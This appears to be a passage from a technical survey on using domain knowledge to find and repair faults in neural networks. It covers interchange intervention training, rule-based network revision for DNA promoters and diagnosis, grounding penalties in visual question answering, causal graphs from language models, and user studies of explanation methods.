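loss = Σ_(b,s) Loss(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V))).

b and s now stand for the base and the source, V is the swapped variable, Π(V) is the group of units assigned to it, and C and N are the outputs of the causal model and the network after the swap. One weight update corrected all six swaps. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so testing its ordinary behaviour could not have revealed either the fault or the repair.

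This kind of training can rule out reasoning shortcuts that ordinary labels allow. In the earlier example, a car stops for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network has exchanged the two concepts. Suppose the source contains only a red light, the base is empty, and the base's "red light" variable is replaced with the source's. The causal model then outputs "stop". The network outputs "go" because its "red light" unit actually detects pedestrians and was off in the source, and the loss corrects this error. The training requires someone to know which concepts each picture contains, because the causal model needs them to compute its output.

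### What the swaps add to extra data

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on pictures of four handwritten digits in a square. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the correct answer. They left certain combinations out of the training data (a 1, 2 or 3 never appeared at the top right, for example) and tested whether networks could handle them.

| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on the test |
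|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Extra task: name the digit in each position | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Extra pictures made by swapping quarters of the image | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Internal swaps within the same position | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Internal swaps between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Internal swaps between positions, plus the extra task | 99.6% | 96.0% |

The ordinary network failed completely. Swapping the network's internal values corrected most of this failure, but only when the swaps moved values from one position to another. Swaps within one position could never put a 2 at the top right, since no training picture had one there. Swapping across positions also requires knowing that a 2 is the same digit wherever it appears.

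Swapping quarters of the image before it enters the network worked almost as well. The two procedures are closely related here because the units Geiger and colleagues chose lie in an early layer, directly above the corresponding quarters of the image. Choosing units nearer the output did not work. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using the causal model to label new combinations of digits, which is a form of the older method of providing better training cases.

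The difference between correct answers and matching internal structure is clearer in a language task. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between artificial sentences such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Training on extra sentences labelled by the causal model gave near-perfect answers, but BERT's units still did not act like the causal model's variable. Training with internal swaps gave near-perfect answers and also made the units act like that variable. The swaps therefore have no advantage here if only the answers matter.

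The method also does not guarantee success, even with a causal model that solves every case. Geiger and colleagues had such a model for a task in which a network follows commands in a grid, such as walking to a small red circle. The method raised the share of correct action sequences for unfamiliar sizes from 42% to 66%, and to 75% with an extra prediction task. For unfamiliar directions, it raised the share from 0% to 0.3%, and to 15% with the extra task.

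The investigator must choose which units to assign to each variable, and this choice can affect the results. In the sentence task, assigning units in BERT's first few layers gave worse results than assigning units from the sixth layer on. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can lead to different results.

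### Whether an alignment means anything

Geiger and colleagues argue that a causal model that passes all the swaps faithfully explains how the network works. Recent papers have examined how much this claim depends on how one matches units to variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes a strict kind of matching, in which a particular set of neurons stands for each variable, from looser kinds, in which the information may be spread through the network in a hidden code. With the looser kinds, the investigator first translates the internal values into another form and then performs the swaps on the translated values.

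The claim that a network implements an algorithm becomes empty if any translation between the two is allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem which implies that, under minimal conditions, "every neural network implements every algorithm". Informally, this is because the network's internal values often still contain all the information in the input. A sufficiently flexible translation can then carry out the algorithm itself, and the investigator wrongly attributes that computation to the network.

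Such translations may matter little in practice if nobody can find them, even if they are mathematically possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) therefore trained translations of increasing complexity, from linear ones to multi-layer reversible networks. More complex translations revealed more algorithms, even in networks that could not solve the task. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn some of the translations that exist according to the theorem.

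The result weakens the case for interchange intervention training less than it weakens the analysis of finished networks. In training, the investigator fixes the units in advance and changes the network until they pass the swaps, so the pass cannot be due to a translation found afterward. The argument matters when someone searches for a translation under which a finished network passes, then concludes that the network has learned the domain rule. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how complex the translation was and whether the same search would also have succeeded on a network that gets the task wrong.

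### The runners under each method

In the BMI network, a penalty based on direction alone only halved the error. But an expert who knows that the slope is +4 can repair the network completely, because the true formula is the only one with that slope that fits the data on the runners.

Deleting arrows would not help, because calorie intake does affect BMI and the fault is a missing arrow from mileage. A design that lets the expert add that arrow would give the network access to mileage, but the runners' data would still not determine how much weight to give it.

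Swaps would fully repair the network. One could combine the intake of a runner who eats 4,000 kilocalories with the mileage of one who runs 10 miles a week, and the causal model would give the correct BMI, 29. But the causal model needs the whole formula to do this, and someone who has the formula doesn't need the network. Interchange intervention training makes more sense for tasks like the four digits, where the rule is easy to write down but nobody can write a formula for recognising the digits.

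## Experiments with wrong, partial or irrelevant knowledge

CREDO assumes that the expert is right, so it would push even a good network towards a false rule. Researchers have tested how much the quality of the knowledge matters by supplying rules they knew to be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant. The earliest of these experiments used networks to correct the rules.

### Finding wrong rules in a diagnosis program

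Expert systems, which were common in the 1980s, drew conclusions from rules that specialists had written, such as "if these findings are present, suspect this disease". Each rule had a strength that showed how firmly the conclusion followed. Fu (2013), in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, treats such a program as a neural network. (The work dates from about 1988, and 2013 is the year of the online copy.) Facts correspond to units, rules to connections and rule strengths to weights, so the usual training procedure can adjust the rules. It changes the strength W of the rule from fact i to conclusion j by

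ΔW_ji = r (T_j − O_j) · dO_j/dW_ji,

where O_j is the program's degree of belief in the conclusion, T_j is the correct degree, and r is a small step size. Rules that keep contributing to wrong conclusions become weaker. Fu deletes a rule once its strength falls below 0.2, because programs of this type treat any belief below 0.2 as zero. Even a certain premise would then give the conclusion too little belief to count.

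Fu tested the procedure on 50 correct rules for diagnosing jaundice and 20 patient cases that these rules diagnosed correctly. In ten runs, Fu added between one and ten rules, supplied by a medical expert, that contradicted medical knowledge. Training removed 44 of the 55 wrong rules and none of the correct ones. (The paper reports an average of 1.9 wrong rules left per run, which is probably a mistake, since the individual runs average 1.1.) In the run with ten wrong rules, two remained and diagnostic accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

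In the run with one wrong rule, all 20 diagnoses were right before training, but training still removed the rule. Presumably the rule had distorted the degrees of belief without changing any diagnosis.

The network could therefore find most rules that conflicted with known cases. But the accuracy figures come from the 20 training cases, not from new patients. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because the correct rules already fitted every case and there was no reason to delete any of them.

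A wrong conclusion can also come from wrong data about the patient. To distinguish wrong data from wrong rules, Fu adds a connection between each recorded finding and the corresponding true finding. Fu then trains the network three times, once with only these connections adjustable, once with only the rules adjustable, and once with both.

- If changing the findings removes the error but changing the rules does not, the data are the likely culprit.
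- If changing the rules removes it but changing the findings does not, the rules are.
- If either change is enough on its own, an expert has to decide.
- If the error disappears only when both can change, both need revision.

The ten runs involved only wrong rules, so they did not test this part of the method.

### From an imperfect theory to a network and back

Fu's procedure can weaken or delete a rule but cannot rewrite its conditions. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) allowed larger revisions. Its main example was recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start the reading of a gene. DNA is a sequence of four bases, written A, G, T and C. Under rules from the biological literature, a promoter needed two binding sites, about 35 and 10 bases before the start of the gene, and a suitable "conformation",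 or twist of the DNA. Each rule required particular bases at particular positions, such as TATAAT near position −10.

These rules were useless as a classifier. Towell and Shavlik tested them on 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, and they recognised none of the promoters, for an accuracy of 50%. A sequence had to match the most common base at every position the rules listed, but none of those bases appears at its position in every promoter, and no promoter in the set had them all.

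The revision works as follows.

1. Create a unit for each conclusion in the rules. Give its conditions large weights, and set a threshold that the unit reaches only when the rule applies.
2. Add connections with weights near zero from inputs that the rules do not mention, so that the network can start to use them.
3. Train the network on labelled sequences.
4. Group the connections into each unit by similar weight, and replace each weight with the average of its group.
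5. Remove groups that make no difference to the unit, and retrain the thresholds.
6. Write each unit as a rule, where possible in the form "at least M of these N conditions hold".

For example, suppose a rule has six conditions, each with a weight of 4, and its unit has a threshold of 22. The unit switches on only when all six hold, because five add up to 20. If training lowers the threshold to 10, any three are enough.

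To illustrate the extraction, Towell and Shavlik use a unit with three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. If the threshold is 11, two large weights add up to 12.2 and switch the unit on. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter, and the rule becomes "at least two of the three inputs with large weights".

The revised promoter rules kept both binding sites but accepted partial matches. One version of the −35 rule required any three of five listed bases. The conformation rules disappeared. A program that revises rules without a network also dropped them, so the network's training was probably not the reason. Towell and Shavlik conclude that bases outside the two binding sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis implies. But one of the conformation rules required exact matches at 17 positions, so the result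 is better evidence against the rules as written than against the idea that the twist of the DNA matters.

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, a longer study of the method by Towell and Shavlik, reports an error rate of 7.5% on new sequences after training on 80. This was about four percentage points better than an ordinary network, and the gap grew to about 20 points when training data were scarce. On another DNA task, with over 2,000 training examples, the ordinary network did two points better. One explanation they consider is that the theory kept the network from finding a very different solution.

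The promoter error rates may be too low. Towell and Shavlik cut all 53 non-promoters at random from one stretch of about 1,500 bases. At 57 bases each, they total 3,021 bases, so many must overlap. Held-out sequences therefore contained some of the same DNA as training sequences, although usually at shifted positions. Since every method used the same sequences, the comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the error rates.

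### How much the original rules contained

In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega classified 93.4% of the same 106 sequences correctly without any training, by making a simple change to the rules and reading them as requiring only a certain number of their conditions to hold, instead of all of them. The choice of number matters, since a randomly chosen reading would be right 76.5% of the time on average. The best readings reached 97.2%, but Ortega found them by testing all the readings on these same sequences, so they might do worse on new ones.

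The biologists' rules therefore contained most of the useful knowledge from the start. If a rule does badly in its strict form, an investigator should try a looser version before discarding it.

*Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories* criticises the promoter rules as a test case because they have very few layers and err only by being too strict. Theories that are too permissive may be harder to repair. Towell and Shavlik found that their method worked best on theories that were too strict, as both of their DNA theories were.

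### Damaging the theory on purpose

Towell and Shavlik next added errors to the promoter theory to see when it would stop being useful. Irrelevant conditions did little harm. Even with one added for every two original conditions, the network did better than an ordinary one. Random extra rules also made little difference, probably because they rarely applied. They had four conditions on average, and a random sequence meets four such conditions once in 256 times.

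Reversing conditions, so that a required base became a forbidden one, did much more damage. With 30% of the conditions reversed, the network did worse than one that started with no theory. Towell and Shavlik conclude that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

They also checked whether the content of the rules mattered or only the shape of the resulting network. Networks with the same connections but random starting weights did no better than ordinary ones. Other networks started with connections only from the inputs used in the rules. After the researchers restored a few of the missing connections, these networks beat ordinary ones but not those built from the full theory. So part of the benefit came from knowing which inputs were relevant, and the rest from knowing how to combine them.

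Training does not always correct a wrong theory. Towell and Shavlik showed this with an artificial problem whose true rule was "exactly two of these six conditions hold". They started networks from 15 damaged versions of the rule, and in seven cases the network could not learn its training examples. Swapping a single required condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this, although an ordinary network could learn the rule from about half of all possible cases. The failure is easy to notice because training accuracy stays low, and training without the rule is then worth trying.

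### When irrelevant knowledge helps just as much

The promoter network benefited from the content of the rules, since false rules made it worse. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran a similar check on a more recent family of corrections in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* and got a very different result.

In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers questions about pictures. Networks often answer from the question alone. For example, if most bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a network can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this shortcut because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data.

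Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to make the network look at the right part of the picture. Both measure how sensitive an answer a is to a region v_i of the picture by adding up the slopes of the answer's probability P with respect to the numbers that describe the region:

S(a, v_i) = Σ_k ∂P(a)/∂v_ik.

HINT penalises the network if its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises it if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to nine percentage points in these experiments.

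Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training with useless cues. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so that the network learned to rely on parts of the image that people had not looked at. In others they assigned random scores, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five runs. In VQA v2, the common answers are similar in training and validation.

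| Cues | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP v2, the useless cues worked as well as the human ones, with no statistically significant differences between them. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. Any of these penalties interferes with training and partly weakens the network's learned preference for common answers. This helps on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and test, and hurts on VQA v2, where they are the same. Accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR.

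To test this explanation, they devised a penalty that uses no information about the picture:

L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0).

BCE is a standard measure of prediction error, P contains the predicted scores of all possible answers, and A contains the correct scores. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP v2, about as good as HINT and SCR.

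The human cues slightly changed which image regions the networks relied on, but did not improve their answers on VQA-CP v2. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the region that influenced it most was not among the three most relevant ones. Networks trained with human cues had the lowest rates of bad grounding, but these were still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

In reply, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the usual training and test data are too poor to show what good cues can do. The cues often mark the wrong objects, and the image features may leave out the object that the question is about. In GQA, another VQA dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 as relevant to each question. Matching them by meaning left only 2.6, so more than half of the cues were wrong. This could explain why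 human cues did no better than random ones, but not why random cues raised accuracy by eight points. A gain of that size is therefore still not evidence that a network has learned to look in the right place.

The same doubt applies to any penalty meant to supply the right reasons. Regularisation alone is a less likely explanation in Ross and colleagues' experiment with grey squares, because accuracy recovered completely. Marking random pixels as irrelevant instead of the squares would test this directly.

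### Learning how far to trust a causal graph

Work from 2026 on causal discovery (working out a causal graph from data) examines how to use a causal graph that may be partly wrong. The work does not debug neural networks, but an investigator may want to use the resulting graph as the domain model when debugging one.

Shan and Zhou (2026), in *PRCD-MAP*, start with a prior, a table that gives the probability P of each possible arrow according to an expert or a language model. They don't assume that these probabilities are reliable. Each arrow has a trust value τ, which changes its probability to

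P̂ = σ(τ · log(P / (1 − P))),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If P is 0.9 and τ is 1, the probability stays at 0.9. With τ = 0.5 it falls to 0.75, and with τ = 0 it becomes 0.5, which says nothing either way. The method then looks for arrows in time-series data and penalises each immediate effect in proportion to 1.5 − P̂, within limits. An arrow with a trusted probability of 0.9 therefore gets a penalty factor of 0.6, while one with an ignored prior gets 1.0. Strong evidence in the data can still overrule the prior.

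The method learns the trust values by comparing the prior with the arrows that the data currently support. Trust in an arrow rises if the data confirm neighbouring arrows. Shan and Zhou prove that trust falls to its minimum if the prior is no better than chance, assuming, among other things, that the effects are estimated accurately enough from the data.

Shan and Zhou measured success by the chance that the method ranks a true arrow above a false one. Priors from a language model raised this chance by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. On traffic data, where the variables were anonymous and gave a language model little information, the method gave the prior less weight. They report that forcing arrows in or out works well when the prior is almost perfect but much worse when it is partly wrong. This is a reason for caution about methods that let an expert delete connections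 permanently.

However, agreement with the data is a poor test of a rule when the data are misleading. For example, a method that weighted rules by how well they fit the runners' data would give little weight to the expert's correct rule about calorie intake.

### Causal graphs from language models

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined graphs from language models with graphs that algorithms learned from data. They used 26 published networks with known graphs and 8 to 70 variables, and generated 10,000 records from each. Three language models gave a total of 18 answers per network, and three algorithms learned graphs from the records. The researchers then averaged the two sets of graphs with equal weight.

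The combined graph was better than both of its sources in 22 of the 26 networks. The algorithms found 80% of the true arrows and the language models 60%. But when the language models found an arrow, its direction was right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms. The algorithms' lower accuracy on direction fits the earlier result that several graphs with different directions can explain the same data.

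Only 7% of the language models' false arrows were true arrows in reverse, while 31% represented effects that pass through another variable. An arrow from dogs to BMI would be a mistake of the second type. It would lead an investigator to expect a direct effect that doesn't exist, and to conclude that a correct network is faulty.

The 96% may not measure reasoning about causes. The 26 graphs are public, so the language models may have trained on them and could be reproducing the arrows from their training data. To address this, Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variables. In the well-known Asia network, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". But another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the new names and descriptions after receiving each network's full definition, including its arrows. The descriptions may therefore hint at the answers, and Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge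 that the descriptions can have causal implications. A model might also recognise a familiar set of variables under new names.

Better evidence would come from graphs that researchers published after the models' training ended, with descriptions written by people who had not seen the arrows. The three models that answered the questions were also small and inexpensive (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini). Stronger models might reason better, but they might also have memorized more of the published graphs.

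### Deciding between the network and the rule

An investigator who finds a network and a domain rule in disagreement can proceed as follows.

1. Check the rule on data that played no part in training the network or in producing the rule. For the BMI example, these could come from a diet trial or from people who do not run.
2. Collect cases in which the network and the rule disagree and the right answer is known. If the network is right about cases that have something in common, as with the penguins, the rule needs an exception. If the rule fails because it demands too much, as with the promoters, it needs a looser form. Someone should also check the recorded data for mistakes.
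3. Correct one copy of the network with the rule, and other copies with deliberately wrong rules, such as the same rule with its direction reversed. Use the same method and the same penalty strength for all of them, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
4. Compare the copies with the original network on a dedicated test set as well as on ordinary data.

For the BMI network, a suitable wrong rule is that each extra thousand kilocalories lowers BMI by 4. Imposing it on the runners' data gives the formula 32 − 4c + 0.1m, which fits every runner perfectly, as the true formula does. For someone who eats 4,000 kilocalories a day and never runs, the copy with the true rule predicts the correct BMI of 32, while the copy with the wrong rule predicts 16, further off than the original network's 20. If both copies had improved equally on such people, the improvement would not have been evidence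 for the expert's rule.

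## Studies of people looking for faults in a model

Much of what people know about a subject has never been written down. A radiologist knows that a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray is not evidence of the patient's age, but she would probably never list this as a rule. Such knowledge can correct a network only if someone who has it inspects the network and notices the fault. Several researchers have tested whether people notice such faults.

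### What the inspector sees

Nobody can judge a network by reading millions of weights, so the people in these studies looked at explanations that a program had computed from the trained network. Three kinds of explanation are common.

- A heatmap marks the influential parts of an input. The simplest version colours the pixels for which the output has the steepest slope.
- A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something that a person has named, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The inspector collects pictures of the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal values that sets them apart from other pictures, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class's score.
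- A ranking of influential training examples lists those whose removal would most change the network's loss on a given test case. If the top examples for an X-ray with a hospital tag all have tags too, the network may be using the tag.

### Networks with known faults

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds on networks that estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, or name dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children just before puberty.

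To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto other pictures and measured

P(prediction with the tag = "pre-puberty" | prediction without the tag ≠ "pre-puberty").

They counted a network as faulty if this probability was above 0.85 for the planted shortcut, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

They then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An ideal heatmap for a faulty network would highlight only the shortcut. The table shows their results for hand X-rays and two types of heatmap, the simple one based on slopes and a variant called guided backpropagation.

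| Heatmaps compared | Tag, slopes | Tag, guided | Blur, slopes | Blur, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and the ideal, on pictures with the shortcut | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound networks, on ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks, on pictures with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Sound network and the ideal, on pictures with the shortcut | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

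The first row covers the case where an inspector already suspects the shortcut and chooses pictures that contain it. Heatmaps revealed the tag fairly well but failed to reveal the blur, which has no edges to highlight and is hard to see even in the original picture.

The second row is for an inspector who doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at ordinary pictures. A high value means the faulty network's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but 0.37 is only a weak similarity on their own scale, so the faulty network's heatmaps differed from the sound network's. This difference may not help the inspector, who usually has only one network. Two sound networks with different random seeds might also differ this much, so their similarity would be a useful baseline.

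The last two rows concern false alarms. The sound network ignores the tag, yet its heatmaps still resembled the map that highlights only the tag. For dog breeds, the sound network's slope heatmaps were closer to this map than the faulty network's were (0.76 against 0.71). An inspector who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a network that does not use it.

Guided backpropagation had the best score for a known tag, but earlier work gives a reason to distrust it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) randomized the weights in the upper layers of a trained network and found that this method's heatmaps hardly changed. The heatmaps must therefore depend mostly on the picture and the lower layers, which would explain why they look so alike for sound and faulty networks.

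The same paper shows that heatmaps are of little use for finding mislabelled training examples. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures. The heatmap for a picture was much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested.

Concept scores raised fewer false alarms. In the 2022 experiments, they revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for those concepts specifically. The scores for parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, did not differ detectably between sound and faulty networks, so an inspector who tested only those concepts would have found nothing wrong.

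An existing method proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the tag came out as a separate segment in only a quarter of the examples, and the method did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Rankings of training examples could even make a faulty network look sound. A common check on such a ranking is whether the top examples belong to the same class as the test case. The top examples passed this check more often in the faulty networks, because every tagged picture belonged to one class.

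An inspector who already suspects that a network relies on the tag can test this better by pasting the tag onto some pictures and checking whether the predictions change than by using any of these explanations. The researchers used the same test to sort the networks. Explanations would be most useful for suggesting what to suspect, but they performed worst at this.

### What participants noticed

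Adebayo and colleagues also showed the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
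|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without the warning. This conclusion is a little too harsh, since all three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the median rating of the faulty network, from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company that received such ratings would probably not withdraw the classifier. Influential examples also lowered the rating of the sound network, so they seem to have made people doubtful in general. Only people with both the warning and concept scores came close to rejecting the faulty network.

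Differences of one point deserve caution, because people who had the warning but no explanation rated the faulty network above the sound one for no obvious reason.

The 2020 paper includes a similar study with 54 people from a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each of five networks, they saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps. One network had no fault. Of the other four, one was trained on randomly assigned labels, one had random weights in its last layer, one was tested on breeds it had never trained on, and one could use the background as a shortcut, because every beagle in its training pictures stood in front of a canyon, every Chihuahua in front of a blue sky, and so on for the other breeds.

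Participants firmly rejected the network with random labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The same was true of the random last layer and the unfamiliar breeds. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely on predictions rather than heatmaps. This is sensible when a network names the wrong breed, and participants could recognize such errors because they knew the breeds or had just read a guide to them. The researchers note that people might behave differently in a field they know nothing about.

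The network with the shortcut is the more important case, because its test pictures had the same backgrounds as in training and its predictions were presumably mostly right. Most participants said that this network's heatmap had highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Whether their ratings reflected this depended on the type of heatmap. With SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the picture, the mean rating was 3.77 for the sound network and 1.98 for the one with the shortcut. With integrated gradients, which add up slopes between a blank image and the picture, the means were 2.81 and 3.05, so participants rated the network with the shortcut slightly higher.

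*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 online participants, who studied a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new examples. In one experiment, people who had seen uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than people who had seen no explanations.

### Switching off features of a text classifier

The most favourable results come from Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, a method that lets people remove parts of a text classifier. Their networks first computed 30 features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words, then combined them into class probabilities:

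p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Here f holds the features, W the weights that connect them to the classes, and b a constant for each class. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities. Q is a table of ones, and setting one of its columns to zero switches off one feature.

The researchers drew a word cloud for each feature, showing the phrases that activated it most. In the main experiments, they asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which class the cloud suggested, if any. If most workers did not choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the last layer.

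Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people could judge a network's features. They trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews to recognise positive and negative opinions, and had workers rate the features. Switching off the ten best-rated features lowered the average macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight) on new reviews from 0.732 to 0.676. Switching off the ten worst-rated features raised it to 0.743. This would be consistent with overfitting to a small training set, but the gain is well within the variation between runs.

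The clearest gain came from networks that sorted online newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". Many of their features for atheism responded to people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, because these appeared often in the atheism posts. The workers' answers led to the removal of about 14 of the 30 features. The score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on websites about the two subjects. The names were therefore a shortcut that helped on unseen newsgroup posts but not on the websites, rather than a case of overfitting to the training posts.

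Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared these repaired networks only with the originals. Removing 14 features at random would have been a useful control, because random cues worked as well as human ones in the experiments on visual question answering. The results on restaurant reviews are somewhat reassuring, because people's choice of features mattered there.

The gains were small where there was no obvious shortcut. Workers removed six features from a classifier of clothing reviews, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. Its score on music reviews rose from 0.695 to 0.701.

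The researchers also tried to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the other whether a message was abusive. They measured bias using the rate of one type of error, such as calling a surgeon a nurse. They calculated how far the rate for texts about men and the rate for texts about women each were from the overall rate, then added the two gaps.

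| Classifier | Measure | Original | Ten workers per feature | One annotator with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Bias | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | Bias | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive or not | Score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

For abusive messages, the workers made the bias worse. Many features responded to abusive phrases about women, and the workers kept these features because the phrases were abusive. The researchers then gave a single annotator an explicit rule to switch off every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced the bias in both classifiers but also lowered accuracy for the abusive messages.

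### Why the results differ

The workers in FIND had an easier job than the people who rated dog classifiers. They answered a small question about what some phrases meant, and a program compared the answer with the weights. They didn't have to notice a fault or decide whether a network was fit for use. DISCO's four judges also assessed a list of phrases, and an expert who edits a causal graph works with variables that already have names.

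The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the inspector knows what to look for and whether the feature has a name. A hospital tag is easy to name, so anyone who suspects it can test for it. Without that suspicion, an inspector may never look at a picture that contains one. Blur is hard both to think of looking for and to name. The annotator with the rule about gendered words knew what to look for and could name it, because the researchers had already looked through the clouds and seen the problem.

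FIND worked less well when the features were hard to name. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment with networks that read the whole text in sequence. Removing the features that people had rated in the middle did more damage than removing the best-rated ones, so the word clouds probably described those features poorly. Larger networks also have many more features, and BERT's basic version has 768 just before its output.

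In image networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes a unit in a common image classifier that reacted to long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces. Its method generates a separate picture of what a unit responds to within each class. Eight computer-vision practitioners chose these pictures over two alternatives as the easiest to understand 80% of the time, and 20 other people did so 43% of the time, but neither group had to find a fault. In a test on waterbirds and landbirds, Ju and colleagues already knew that the background was the shortcut. They looked at pictures for 30 of the 2,048 units and picked out six units whose pictures showed water or forest.

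More recent work tries to name the features before people see them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes sessions in which six computer science students marked concepts as spurious in networks that base their predictions on a list of concepts. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the moments in a recording that explain a classifier's decision, have audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to find descriptions that recur. A person then checks the list for shortcuts. This could help find a sound that nobody suspected, if the models describe it correctly.

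Judging a prepared list is still different from finding a fault in one's own work. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such evaluations might not carry over to real use.

### How practitioners look for faults

In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked people how they test and repair their own networks. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check. They sent some of these respondents further questions about their experience and have so far interviewed four, all academic researchers, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The findings are preliminary and come from a very small group, selected partly for the detail of their written answers.

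The four used software that records and plots training progress, but also relied on print statements, their own scripts and small trial runs. One asked ChatGPT to write code to investigate problems. They often traced faults to badly formatted or unusual data, which they had to check by hand. Existing tools could show that something was wrong but rarely why. One wanted a tool that would respond to a rising test loss, a typical sign of overfitting, by suggesting a remedy such as a lower learning rate or more data. They complained that tutorials cover building networks on clean data but not debugging them on real data. They did not want full automation, because they thought difficult faults would still need human judgement.

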